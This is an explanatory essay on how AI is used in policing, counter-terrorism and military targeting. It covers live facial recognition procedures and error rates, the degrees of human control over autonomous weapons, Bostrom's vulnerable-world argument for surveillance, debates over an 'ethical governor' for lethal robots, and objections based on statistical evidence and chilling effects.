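# AI in policing, counter-terrorism and military targeting: performance, oversight and human control

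## What these systems do and who checks them

Police forces, intelligence agencies, armed forces and some private companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search video, messages and records for people or things that may be a threat. The software usually produces an alert that a person, object or message may be dangerous. Someone is then supposed to decide how to respond, but some weapons act without that decision.

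### One alert, from camera to record

Live facial recognition is the easiest case to follow because British police publish their rules and results. The software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a set of images of wanted or suspected people.

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers a pilot on the railways, sets out the steps in most detail. A senior officer first authorises the operation, after considering whether a less intrusive method would be enough. Officers choose a watchlist and put up signs. The camera films everyone who walks through a defined zone, and the software turns each sufficiently clear face into a set of numbers that describe its features. It uses those numbers to compare the face with the images on the watchlist and scores how alike the faces are. If a score passes a threshold that the police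 set beforehand, the system raises an alert.

An officer or a trained operator then compares the two pictures and considers whether the light, the crowd or the person's appearance could have caused a false match. Under the policy, an alert alone never justifies an arrest, a search or detention. The officer must make further checks, normally by talking to the person, and afterwards tells the operator what happened. The software immediately deletes the face data of anyone who did not match the watchlist. The police delete the watchlist and the data from matches within 24 hours, unless the law on evidence or complaints requires them to keep any of it. They can keep ordinary camera footage for 31 days. A register records who authorised the operation, where and when it took place, how many alerts were true or false, the apparent age, sex and race of the people concerned, and the outcome of each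 encounter.

London's Metropolitan Police, a separate force, publish a log of this kind, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). It includes a deployment of five and a quarter hours on the High Road in Wood Green, north London, on 18 March 2026. The system compared about 31,360 faces with a watchlist of 17,338 and raised 22 alerts. The force confirmed 19 of these as correct and two as wrong, and counted one more as correct but unconfirmed. Ten alerts led to an arrest, one to some other outcome and 11 to no action. A correct alert that leads to no action may still be useful, because police also put people on watchlists when a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers may find that they are complying.

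### Four different tasks

Matching a face against a watchlist means judging whether two pictures show the same person. An officer nearby can check the result by comparing the pictures and then asking the person's name.

Object recognition software looks for a type of thing, so it needs no list of individuals. A camera system might raise an alert when something shaped like a gun appears in someone's hand, and its typical mistake would be to flag a phone or an umbrella. Searches for vehicles often combine object recognition with identification. In NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), a sheriff's lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, said his department combined city camera footage with licence plate data and found a man who had shot a police officer.

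Predictive software may forecast where burglaries will cluster next week or which offenders are likely to commit another crime. British police were already using machine learning to predict reoffending when Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, studied the field for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Much of preventive policing depends on forecasts like these. They are also the hardest output to check, because a reviewer has nothing like a second photograph to compare with a risk score. Babuta and colleagues thought that systems predicting what an individual will do were likely to be of limited value for assessing threats. They were more hopeful about software that gathers information from many sources and flags items for an analyst.

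Choosing a military target can involve all of this at once. A decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject, might identify a vehicle in drone footage, link it to an intercepted phone, and add it to a list for a commander. A mistaken strike kills people, a far more serious result than the unpleasant conversation a passer-by has after a mistaken alert in Wood Green. Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, proposes treating that whole chain as a weapon system in its own right.

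### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

Any such system can miss a real threat or flag a harmless person. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are real threats. The base rate, the share of real threats among everyone the system examines, is then 1%. The table gives invented results for this crowd at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
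| Real threats flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Real threats missed | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless people flagged | 99 | 10 |
| Harmless people left alone | 891 | 980 |
| Sensitivity (share of real threats flagged) | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate (share of harmless people flagged) | 10% | about 1% |
| Precision (share of alerts that are correct) | about 8% | about 41% |

Raising the threshold spares 89 harmless people a false alert and lets two more threats through. A better system could improve both figures, but moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The right setting depends on the consequences of each error. The lower threshold may well be sensible if a miss could mean a bombing and a false alert means a quick look inside a bag, but it probably isn't if armed officers respond to every alert.

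Tests of a real product show the same pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) compared video of 401 volunteers, who had walked through crowds past police cameras in London and Cardiff, with about 180,000 custody photographs. Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 on the product's scale reduced sensitivity from 94% to 83%. For a watchlist of 18,000 faces, it also reduced the expected rate of false alerts from 1 in 830 passes to fewer than 1 in 20,000. A watchlist ten times as long should produce about ten times as many false alerts, because each passer-by has more chances to resemble somebody on it. Sensitivity would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones.

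The threshold also affected which groups were wrongly matched. At a threshold of 45, with the full set of photographs, the software wrongly matched Black women on 5% of their passes and white women on none. At 61 and above, it wrongly matched nobody. The numbers are small (a threshold of 45 produced 48 false alerts, involving 27 people), but the laboratory found the differences at 50 and below too large to attribute to chance.

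Police usually publish the false positive rate, which is the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert. It is easy to confuse with precision, the share of alerts that are correct. In Wood Green, the two false alerts made up 0.006% of the faces scanned and 9% of the alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the Metropolitan Police's own figure as 0.0003%, which is also a share of faces scanned, in this case more than three million. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports on the railway pilot in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The pilot scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, so its precision was zero despite a very low false positive rate. These totals don't show whether almost nobody on the watchlist came through the stations or the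 system missed those who did. Operational records provide little evidence of sensitivity, the share of wanted people passing the cameras whom the system detects, because they don't record those it misses.

### In, on and out of the loop

The railway policy keeps a human in the loop, because nothing happens to the passer-by until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles while the crew supervises. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone intervening after it is switched on.

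US military policy uses a version of these categories. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* equates this with "human out of the loop". The directive sets an approval process for such weapons rather than banning them. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise what the Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

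Yet a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 maintained that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is hard to reconcile with an approval process for weapons that pick their own targets, unless "in the loop" includes the person who switched the weapon on. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, people routinely confuse the different classes of weapon. The wording now matters in practice because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. In an open letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the secretary what would protect troops and allies if a revision cut testing or curtailed commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026).

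A person in the loop may also have little to do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe workers whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, which gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can have the same effect even when the reviewer is free to refuse. Some writers therefore call for meaningful human control, which means that the system must respond to human reasons and that someone who understands it must be answerable for what it does.

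### Control, oversight and audit

Control is the power to stop one action before it does harm. Oversight is ongoing supervision of how an organisation uses the system, and an audit is a later examination by someone other than the operator. Researchers define these terms differently. Manheim and Homewood use "control" only for measures before or during operation and count later review as oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "oversight" for all monitoring and intervention, including a real-time layer in which a person overrides a single output. When an officer dismisses a bad alert, Manheim and Homewood would call it control, while Gaube, Langer and colleagues would call it real-time oversight.

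In the railway pilot, that officer and the commander on duty both have control, and the commander can suspend or end the whole operation. A board oversees the pilot and approves every document and change. The force's own head of intelligence chairs the board, so this oversight is internal and audit has to come from elsewhere. For instance, after tests found bias in a facial recognition algorithm, the UK government asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the technology. The deletion rules exist for good reasons, but they make auditing harder. Once the face data has been deleted, an inspector can count the false alerts but cannot look again at most of the faces.

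New Orleans had fewer of these checks. In 2022 its city council limited police use of facial recognition to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee the searches. The rules assumed that the police would run the searches. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) reports that a nonprofit, Project NOLA, ran some 200 facial recognition cameras on private property and sent alerts, with locations, to an app on officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests from 2023 on. Shortly before the *Washington Post* published an investigation, the police department said it would suspend them. Project NOLA's founder, Bryan Lagarde, told NPR (2025) that he asks for a case number with every police request and plans to publish how many requests he receives. These are real safeguards, but Lagarde designed them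 and applies them himself.

### How widely such systems are in use in 2026

Hundreds of US police departments now have a real-time crime centre, a hub that shows camera feeds and other data on one set of screens. Many run on AI software such as Fusus, from the police technology company Axon. It combines body cameras, dashboard cameras, emergency calls, gunshot detectors and surveillance cameras, including those of businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies used it in 2024, and the number has more than doubled since, according to Axon, as cited by NPR. A police captain in Oklahoma City said that without it, his analysts would have to work across 40 separate systems. Watford (2026) adds in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that police increasingly use AI to search jail calls, social media records and case files, while state legislatures and departments are still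 writing the rules.

The government told the UK Parliament that every police force in Britain routinely uses retrospective facial recognition, which compares a face in a stored image with a database after an event. Police use live facial recognition in fewer places, but often. The Metropolitan Police logged more than 200 deployments between January and August 2026, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024.

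Intelligence agencies disclose much less. The study for GCHQ relied mainly on confidential interviews, and the researchers removed or reworded sensitive passages after consulting their partners. It identified uses including translation, recognising speakers and objects, and sifting material from bulk collection. *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a United Nations report by UNICRI and UNCCT, listed six possible uses, including predicting terrorist activity and spotting signs of radicalisation. Companies do part of this work on their own platforms. Facebook said publicly that over two years it had removed more than 26 million pieces of content from groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaida.

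Allied armed forces use AI in targeting under different rules. Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations among them, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems) in any autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

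People who accept these facts still disagree about what should happen next. Some want AI to take over much of the work of detecting and preventing crime, terrorism and armed attack because they think it can do that work better than humans. Others think it is wrong to watch people and predict their behaviour in this way, even when it works. A more common view in governments and police forces is that it is acceptable as long as the law limits it and humans keep control. Some critics worry more about who controls the software than about the software itself, because a later government could use a system built to find terrorists to find dissidents.

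## The case for giving detection and prevention to machines

The proposal that machines should take over much of this work runs as follows.

1. Some attacks do so much harm that punishing the attacker afterwards is no remedy. Someone has to stop them beforehand.
2. The signs of a coming attack lie scattered among more messages, payments, journeys and camera footage than people could ever read.
3. Machines read faster than people and apply the same standard to the last file of the night as to the first. They don't get tired or frightened, and they don't want revenge.
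4. So machines should do the watching, and perhaps some of the stopping too.

Two British attacks suggest that there can be warning signs for a machine to find. McKendrick (2019) describes both in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House. Before the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in May 2013, a social media company had closed 11 accounts linked to one of his attackers. One account contained an exchange that a parliamentary committee later described as the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack. Before the Manchester suicide bombing of 2017, an experimental algorithm had identified the bomber as someone worth closer investigation. However, these cases were chosen with hindsight, and the value of such an alert depends on how many harmless people the same method identifies.

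Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the machines do less harm through their mistakes than they prevent by stopping attacks, and if no milder measure would work. Most of the disagreement is about these two conditions.

### The urn of inventions

Societies tolerate some failure in ordinary policing. No state prevents every murder, for example. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if technology made that failure rate intolerable. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and he thinks they have avoided a black ball mainly through luck.

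Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Other physicists would have made the same discovery even if Szilard had kept quiet. Governments could have seized batteries and banned glass-making, but plenty of glass would have remained. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

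Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if people go on developing technology, they will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no world institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

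He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance would help with some much more than others.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What surveillance would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Possibly the only general remedy |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Unclear; it might make conflict between states worse |
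| 2b | A great many people profit from small harms that add up | Global warming several times as severe | Often unnecessary, because the authorities can penalise people afterwards |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody recognises in time | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little, because nobody knows what to look for |

The case for watching everybody therefore rests almost entirely on Type 1.

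### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Arrests follow only in the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings.

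The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide a person's identity until an investigation needs it. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, which includes most indoor spaces. A human is in the loop for every intervention, but the officers see only what the software sends them, so if it misses a plot, no human has a chance to catch it.

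He calculates that at $140 per person per year the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output. For eight billion people that comes to about $1.1 trillion. He thinks it could save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, if it "works as advertised". That condition would be hard to meet, because real plotters are so rare that even an accurate system could produce mostly false alerts.

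The paper doesn't recommend any of this. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He asserts that a general ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and that this is a reason to develop those capacities. He holds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He says very little about the dangers of surveillance because he thinks readers already know them well, and he warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the objections are weak. He explains in a note that he chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the full range of uses such a system could have.

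The argument supports only a capacity to stop acts that a very large majority condemns and that would cause destruction on an enormous scale. By the paper's standards, even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were "insignificantly small-scale", so the argument gives hardly any direct support to using AI against burglary or ordinary terrorism. A single country's system would not be enough. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone else.

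Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears to build the system. A reliable one would take many years to build, while the warning might last hours or days. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. One option would be to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to switch the system on.

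### Whether the premises hold

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. He gives no survey or count to support the figure, but he points out that al-Qaida and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. A sceptic can answer that wanting to kill millions is different from being able to, and that very few people have caused mass death with the means already available. That record is hard to interpret, because such attacks may be harder than they look, the people who want to commit them may be incompetent, or existing police work may be better than people realise.

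He replies that the exact number of such people matters little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might take hundreds of people with a bomb each, or one person with a pathogen. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in each power of ten between one and a million, a range of six powers. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which removes about 5% of the risk, or about 10% if the range covers three powers. The calculation is sound, but the even spread is an assumption, since nobody knows the real distribution.

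In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group. Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers so much in China's Cultural Revolution that she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. Creeping surveillance could then create more of the enemies it is meant to catch. The worry is reasonable, but he supports it with a novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, and he doesn't measure the effect. The arithmetic about halving also weakens his objection. If halving the group removes so little risk, doubling it should add about as little, so surveillance could probably still be worthwhile if it made some enemies, but only if it worked well.

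Another objection is that defences may keep pace with threats. Faster vaccines and better protective equipment would blunt a biological attack without anyone watching the population. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster research might shorten the time people are exposed. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, which he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without new policing. He adds that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. For example, fire does less damage where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighters and laws.

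Yet Nielsen doesn't think it is safe to assume the friendly view. He held it for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts still hold it without having argued for it. To show how a danger might stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there until somebody understood enough chemistry to start one, which could then spread across the sands and burn everything in its path. He has done only basic checks on the chemistry. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. He thinks this gains time but can't solve cases in which attack has a permanent advantage over defence.

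Ćirković would rather identify "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that would by default destroy civilization, before anyone invents them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that governments could see which lines of research lead to dangerous ones. A good map would also help attackers, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing dangerous information.

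Narrower controls have a better record. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one, largely because the material is so hard to make or obtain. Bostrom suggests starting with such measures in biology. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff, and a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that fewer people would own the machines that make it. He objects that such controls protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while. They fail if the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries. Existing laboratory rules also differ between countries, and they focus on samples of dangerous organisms although information is increasingly the greater worry. These objections may be right, but for the dangers that people can identify today, controls on materials and laboratories look like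 a much better trade-off than making everyone wear a camera.

Total surveillance might itself cause a catastrophe. Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, often their own citizens, and a world system would leave opponents nowhere to organise. The power to prevent a disaster doesn't give rulers a reason to use it well. Bostrom accepts that political progress might end for good if a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured a world government. He gives three answers. Designers could require permission from several independent bodies before the system operates, and show each decision-maker only the information they need. Building a system carefully in calm times might prevent people from building a worse one in a panic. And even if the risk of totalitarianism did rise, protection from Type 1 threats might be worth it.

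Nielsen develops the first answer as "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning a system with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that it will protect liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He is struck by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with what they know, and notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because Apple has competitors and can't imprison anyone. Neither Nielsen nor Bostrom has a design. Nielsen says one would take extensive work, and Bostrom leaves open how likely such safeguards are to succeed in practice.

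### Prediction in place of suspicion

Most counter-terrorism deals with attacks far below Bostrom's threshold, and McKendrick's argument is more relevant to these. Security agencies try to prevent attacks, so they already have to predict who might carry one out. They usually start from known suspects and partly discovered plots. AI would let them analyse the routine activity of a whole population for patterns that reveal people they had never heard of.

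She answers the objection that this would mean more surveillance by arguing that the old limits on surveillance are disappearing anyway. Watching people used to be so expensive that agencies had to choose whom to watch, but cameras, data storage and automatic analysis keep getting cheaper. (She was writing before general-purpose language models made it easy to read text in bulk.) Accurate predictions about who deserves attention might restrain agencies if cost no longer does.

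Automated detection could also replace suspicion of whole groups. McKendrick calculates from British figures that fewer than three in 10,000 male converts to Islam have a terrorism conviction, while more than 90% of convicted terrorists come from outside that group. Police who watched every male convert would waste nearly all their effort and still miss most of the terrorists. German authorities once looked for "sleeper cells" by selecting people on fixed characteristics such as religion and checking them against other databases. The Federal Constitutional Court found this unconstitutional in the absence of a specific threat. A model based on behaviour, such as communications or travel patterns, might be fairer. An agency could test this by measuring the model's sensitivity and precision and checking whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. If the model halved the number of airport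 searches, the authorities could tell travellers so without revealing how it worked.

Her strict conditions would require agencies to validate a model before using it. Software would do the first stage of analysis and delete most of the data, so that no analyst browsed through it. Only authorised models could search the data, to limit function creep, the spread of a system to unapproved purposes. An alert would call for human attention but would not count as proof. Agencies would keep access to each kind of data only while it demonstrably improved the predictions.

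The proposal depends on accurate prediction, which McKendrick concedes may be impossible. Terrorism is rare, tactics change quickly, and people become involved in many different ways. Her main example of software that identifies individual terrorists is a leaked US programme that analysed phone records in Pakistan, and she judges that it was not effective in its own right. Better prediction would also protect people's rights only if agencies gave up cruder methods, and an agency under pressure to prevent the next attack has good reason to keep both.

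### Machines and the laws of war

Both writers leave the decision to intervene with a person. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and argues that machines could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. The US Army partly funded his research. Arkin uses "autonomy" roughly as the Pentagon's directive does, to mean that the weapon selects its own targets, not that it has free will.

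He compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave under fire. An article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum lists the advantages he sees in robots. A robot can take risks to protect civilians, which soldiers learn to do but sometimes find difficult. Its designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement. It can combine information from more sources before it fires, and it can report violations by anyone on the battlefield, including its own side. He accepts that such systems will sometimes fail. In a talk reported by the Naval Postgraduate School, he said they would succeed if they made fewer mistakes than humans.

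Some of these benefits don't require a machine that decides to kill. An unarmed robot could record violations, as could the mixed teams of soldiers and machines that Arkin (2020) describes in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*. A remote drone pilot isn't in danger either, so has less reason to shoot out of fear. The claim specific to machines that make that decision is that software could apply the laws of war better than a person who has time to think.

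Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, proposes an "ethical governor" for this purpose. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The governor checks each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if it violates any prohibition, or if the rules don't positively require force. Otherwise, it estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. If the governor can't reduce the expected harm to a level justified by the target's military importance, the weapon doesn't fire.

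The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that the governor depends on facts it can't obtain. Before it can apply a rule against shooting civilians, it has to identify them. Sharkey argued that sensors couldn't do this reliably, that the law provides no definition of a civilian precise enough to program, and that there is no agreed measure for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Machine vision has improved enormously since then, which weakens his objection about sensors. His other objections have weakened less, because whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep may depend on facts that a camera can't capture.

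Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that killing someone lawfully requires a human being to judge that particular case, much as a criminal trial does, and that states have a duty not to delegate this judgement to a machine. His objection would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. But if the machine really were more accurate than a person, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting more civilian deaths. Only what happens in actual wars can settle whether it is more accurate.

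The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, doubts that either an ethical governor or human oversight would make up for a robot's limited ability to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. He is more sympathetic to confining such weapons to narrow settings. Arkin also wants to restrict them to specialised missions, such as countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of the Korean demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states. Such limits make the machine's task easier, but they also reduce the number of lives it could save, because they keep it out of many of the crowded places where frightened soldiers kill civilians.

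## The case against watching and predicting even when it works

Better sensors and software would answer many objections to these systems, but some critics object to them however accurate they are. A thought experiment helps to separate their objections from the rest. In it, a detector watches everyone all the time. It raises an alert only when someone is about to commit a crime and would certainly go through with it, and it never misses a case. An officer then arrives in time to prevent the crime, so there are no victims, and eventually the prisons are empty.

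Someone who cares only about safety and accuracy would probably find nothing wrong with surveillance and prediction that work. Some objections apply even to a perfect detector, but others are actually complaints about error.

### Stopping people who have done nothing yet

An officer who acts on a prediction stops someone who hasn't committed the predicted crime. Criminal law normally waits until someone planning a crime has taken a real step, such as an attempt, partly because people change their minds. Even if the detector picks out only people who wouldn't change their minds, a court that punished them would be punishing an act that never took place.

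Preventing a crime is different from punishing it. If an officer stands in the doorway, the would-be burglar goes home without a conviction. The harm to the suspect therefore depends largely on what police do after an alert, and in counter-terrorism the consequences can be severe. ICCT's *States’ Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022) gives the example of RADAR-iTE, a risk assessment tool that Germany's federal police introduced in 2017 for people they suspect of Islamist extremism. A high score can lead to wiretaps, electronic monitoring or preventive detention, which puts a person in much the same position as a convict, but without a trial.

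Real forecasts are also only probabilities, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a high probability is enough to hold someone responsible. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 people in its seats, but only 499 of them paid. The others climbed the fence, and there are no tickets to show who paid. The organisers sue one spectator. A civil court asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the chance that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, so it seems the organisers should win. By the same reasoning, they should win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

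Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* describes a criminal version devised by the legal scholar Charles Nesson. In it, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard join in murdering a guard, while the other hides in a shed. If nobody can tell who hid, each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, yet most people are reluctant to convict any of them on that figure alone.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggests that a guilty verdict needs evidence with the right causal connection to the crime. Suppose a taxi causes an accident at night, and 60% of the taxis in town are red. That percentage has no causal link to this accident. A witness's report that the taxi looked red does have one, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to her. Thomson doesn't claim that such evidence is more reliable, and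 eyewitnesses are often wrong. She also accepts some statistics as individual evidence. If a company's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, she counts the figures as individual evidence of discrimination, because an intention to discriminate would explain them. A class handout on MIT OpenCourseWare gives her conclusion as the principle that a correct verdict shouldn't be just luck.

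One reply is that courts should simply try to make as few mistakes as possible. Shaviro observes that if one company runs 80% of the buses that could have hit a pedestrian, ruling against it would seem to minimise the risk of a wrong decision. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, adds that refusing to rely on statistics also harms people. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, had often breathed asbestos dust at several companies and could not prove which exposure had caused it. Under the usual rules every employer would have escaped liability, so British courts made exceptions. But Ross's argument is about compensation, and he thinks criminal proof needs a stricter standard.

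In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher asked why the law should care about these philosophical distinctions if statistics lead to more correct verdicts. They answered by pointing to incentives. If a spectator at the rodeo knows that the court will look only at the total number of gatecrashers, he has little reason to pay, because paying will hardly change the evidence against him.

The perfect detector has none of these faults, because its alerts depend on what each person is going to do and aren't right by luck. The argument about statistical evidence therefore works only against imperfect systems, and against some much more than others. It is strong against a score based on age, address or religion, which people can do little or nothing about, and weak against software that finds someone's own written plan for an attack. It is also an argument about verdicts, and an officer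 who uses a score only to decide where to look first needs much less justification than a court that convicts.

### What people stop reading

Surveillance can also change what people do when they are breaking no law. Researchers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because they have to count things people didn't do. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied it using the press reports of June 2013 about secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet communications on an enormous scale.

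Penney took the terms that the Department of Homeland Security listed under "terrorism" for monitoring social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles on the English Wikipedia. These articles received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

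He then used a regression to separate a sudden drop in views from longer trends, and found an immediate fall of more than 30%. The article on Hamas distorted this result because its readership had soared during two wars in Gaza. Without it, the fall was just under 25%, and views that had been rising by about 41,000 a month began falling by about 26,000 a month. Finally, he compared the 30 most sensitive articles with others that he thought readers would have no reason to avoid.

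| English Wikipedia articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 sensitive articles on terrorism | 26% (25% after a correction for links between successive months) | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% (7% after the same correction) | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% | No |
| All articles | 15% | Yes |

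More than half of the fall in the terrorism articles may have nothing to do with surveillance, since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views that month. The remaining fall of about 10 percentage points is still twice the 5% fall that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had found in Google searches for sensitive terms. But some of it could be seasonal, because many students finish their courses in June and may look up terrorism more often than bridges. Penney had no true control group, because the surveillance could have affected anyone, and he couldn't tell where the readers lived or whether they had read the same material elsewhere. His data end after 14 months, so they can't show whether the effect was permanent.

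He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint. Together, the evidence suggests that the effect is real but probably moderate.

In *Under Surveillance*, an experiment published the same year, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government monitors what people do online, then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes on Islamic State. The reminder made participants less willing to give their opinion if they thought the monitoring was justified and believed they were in the minority. Stoycheff controlled who saw the reminder, so this is better evidence of cause, but she measured only what people said they would do.

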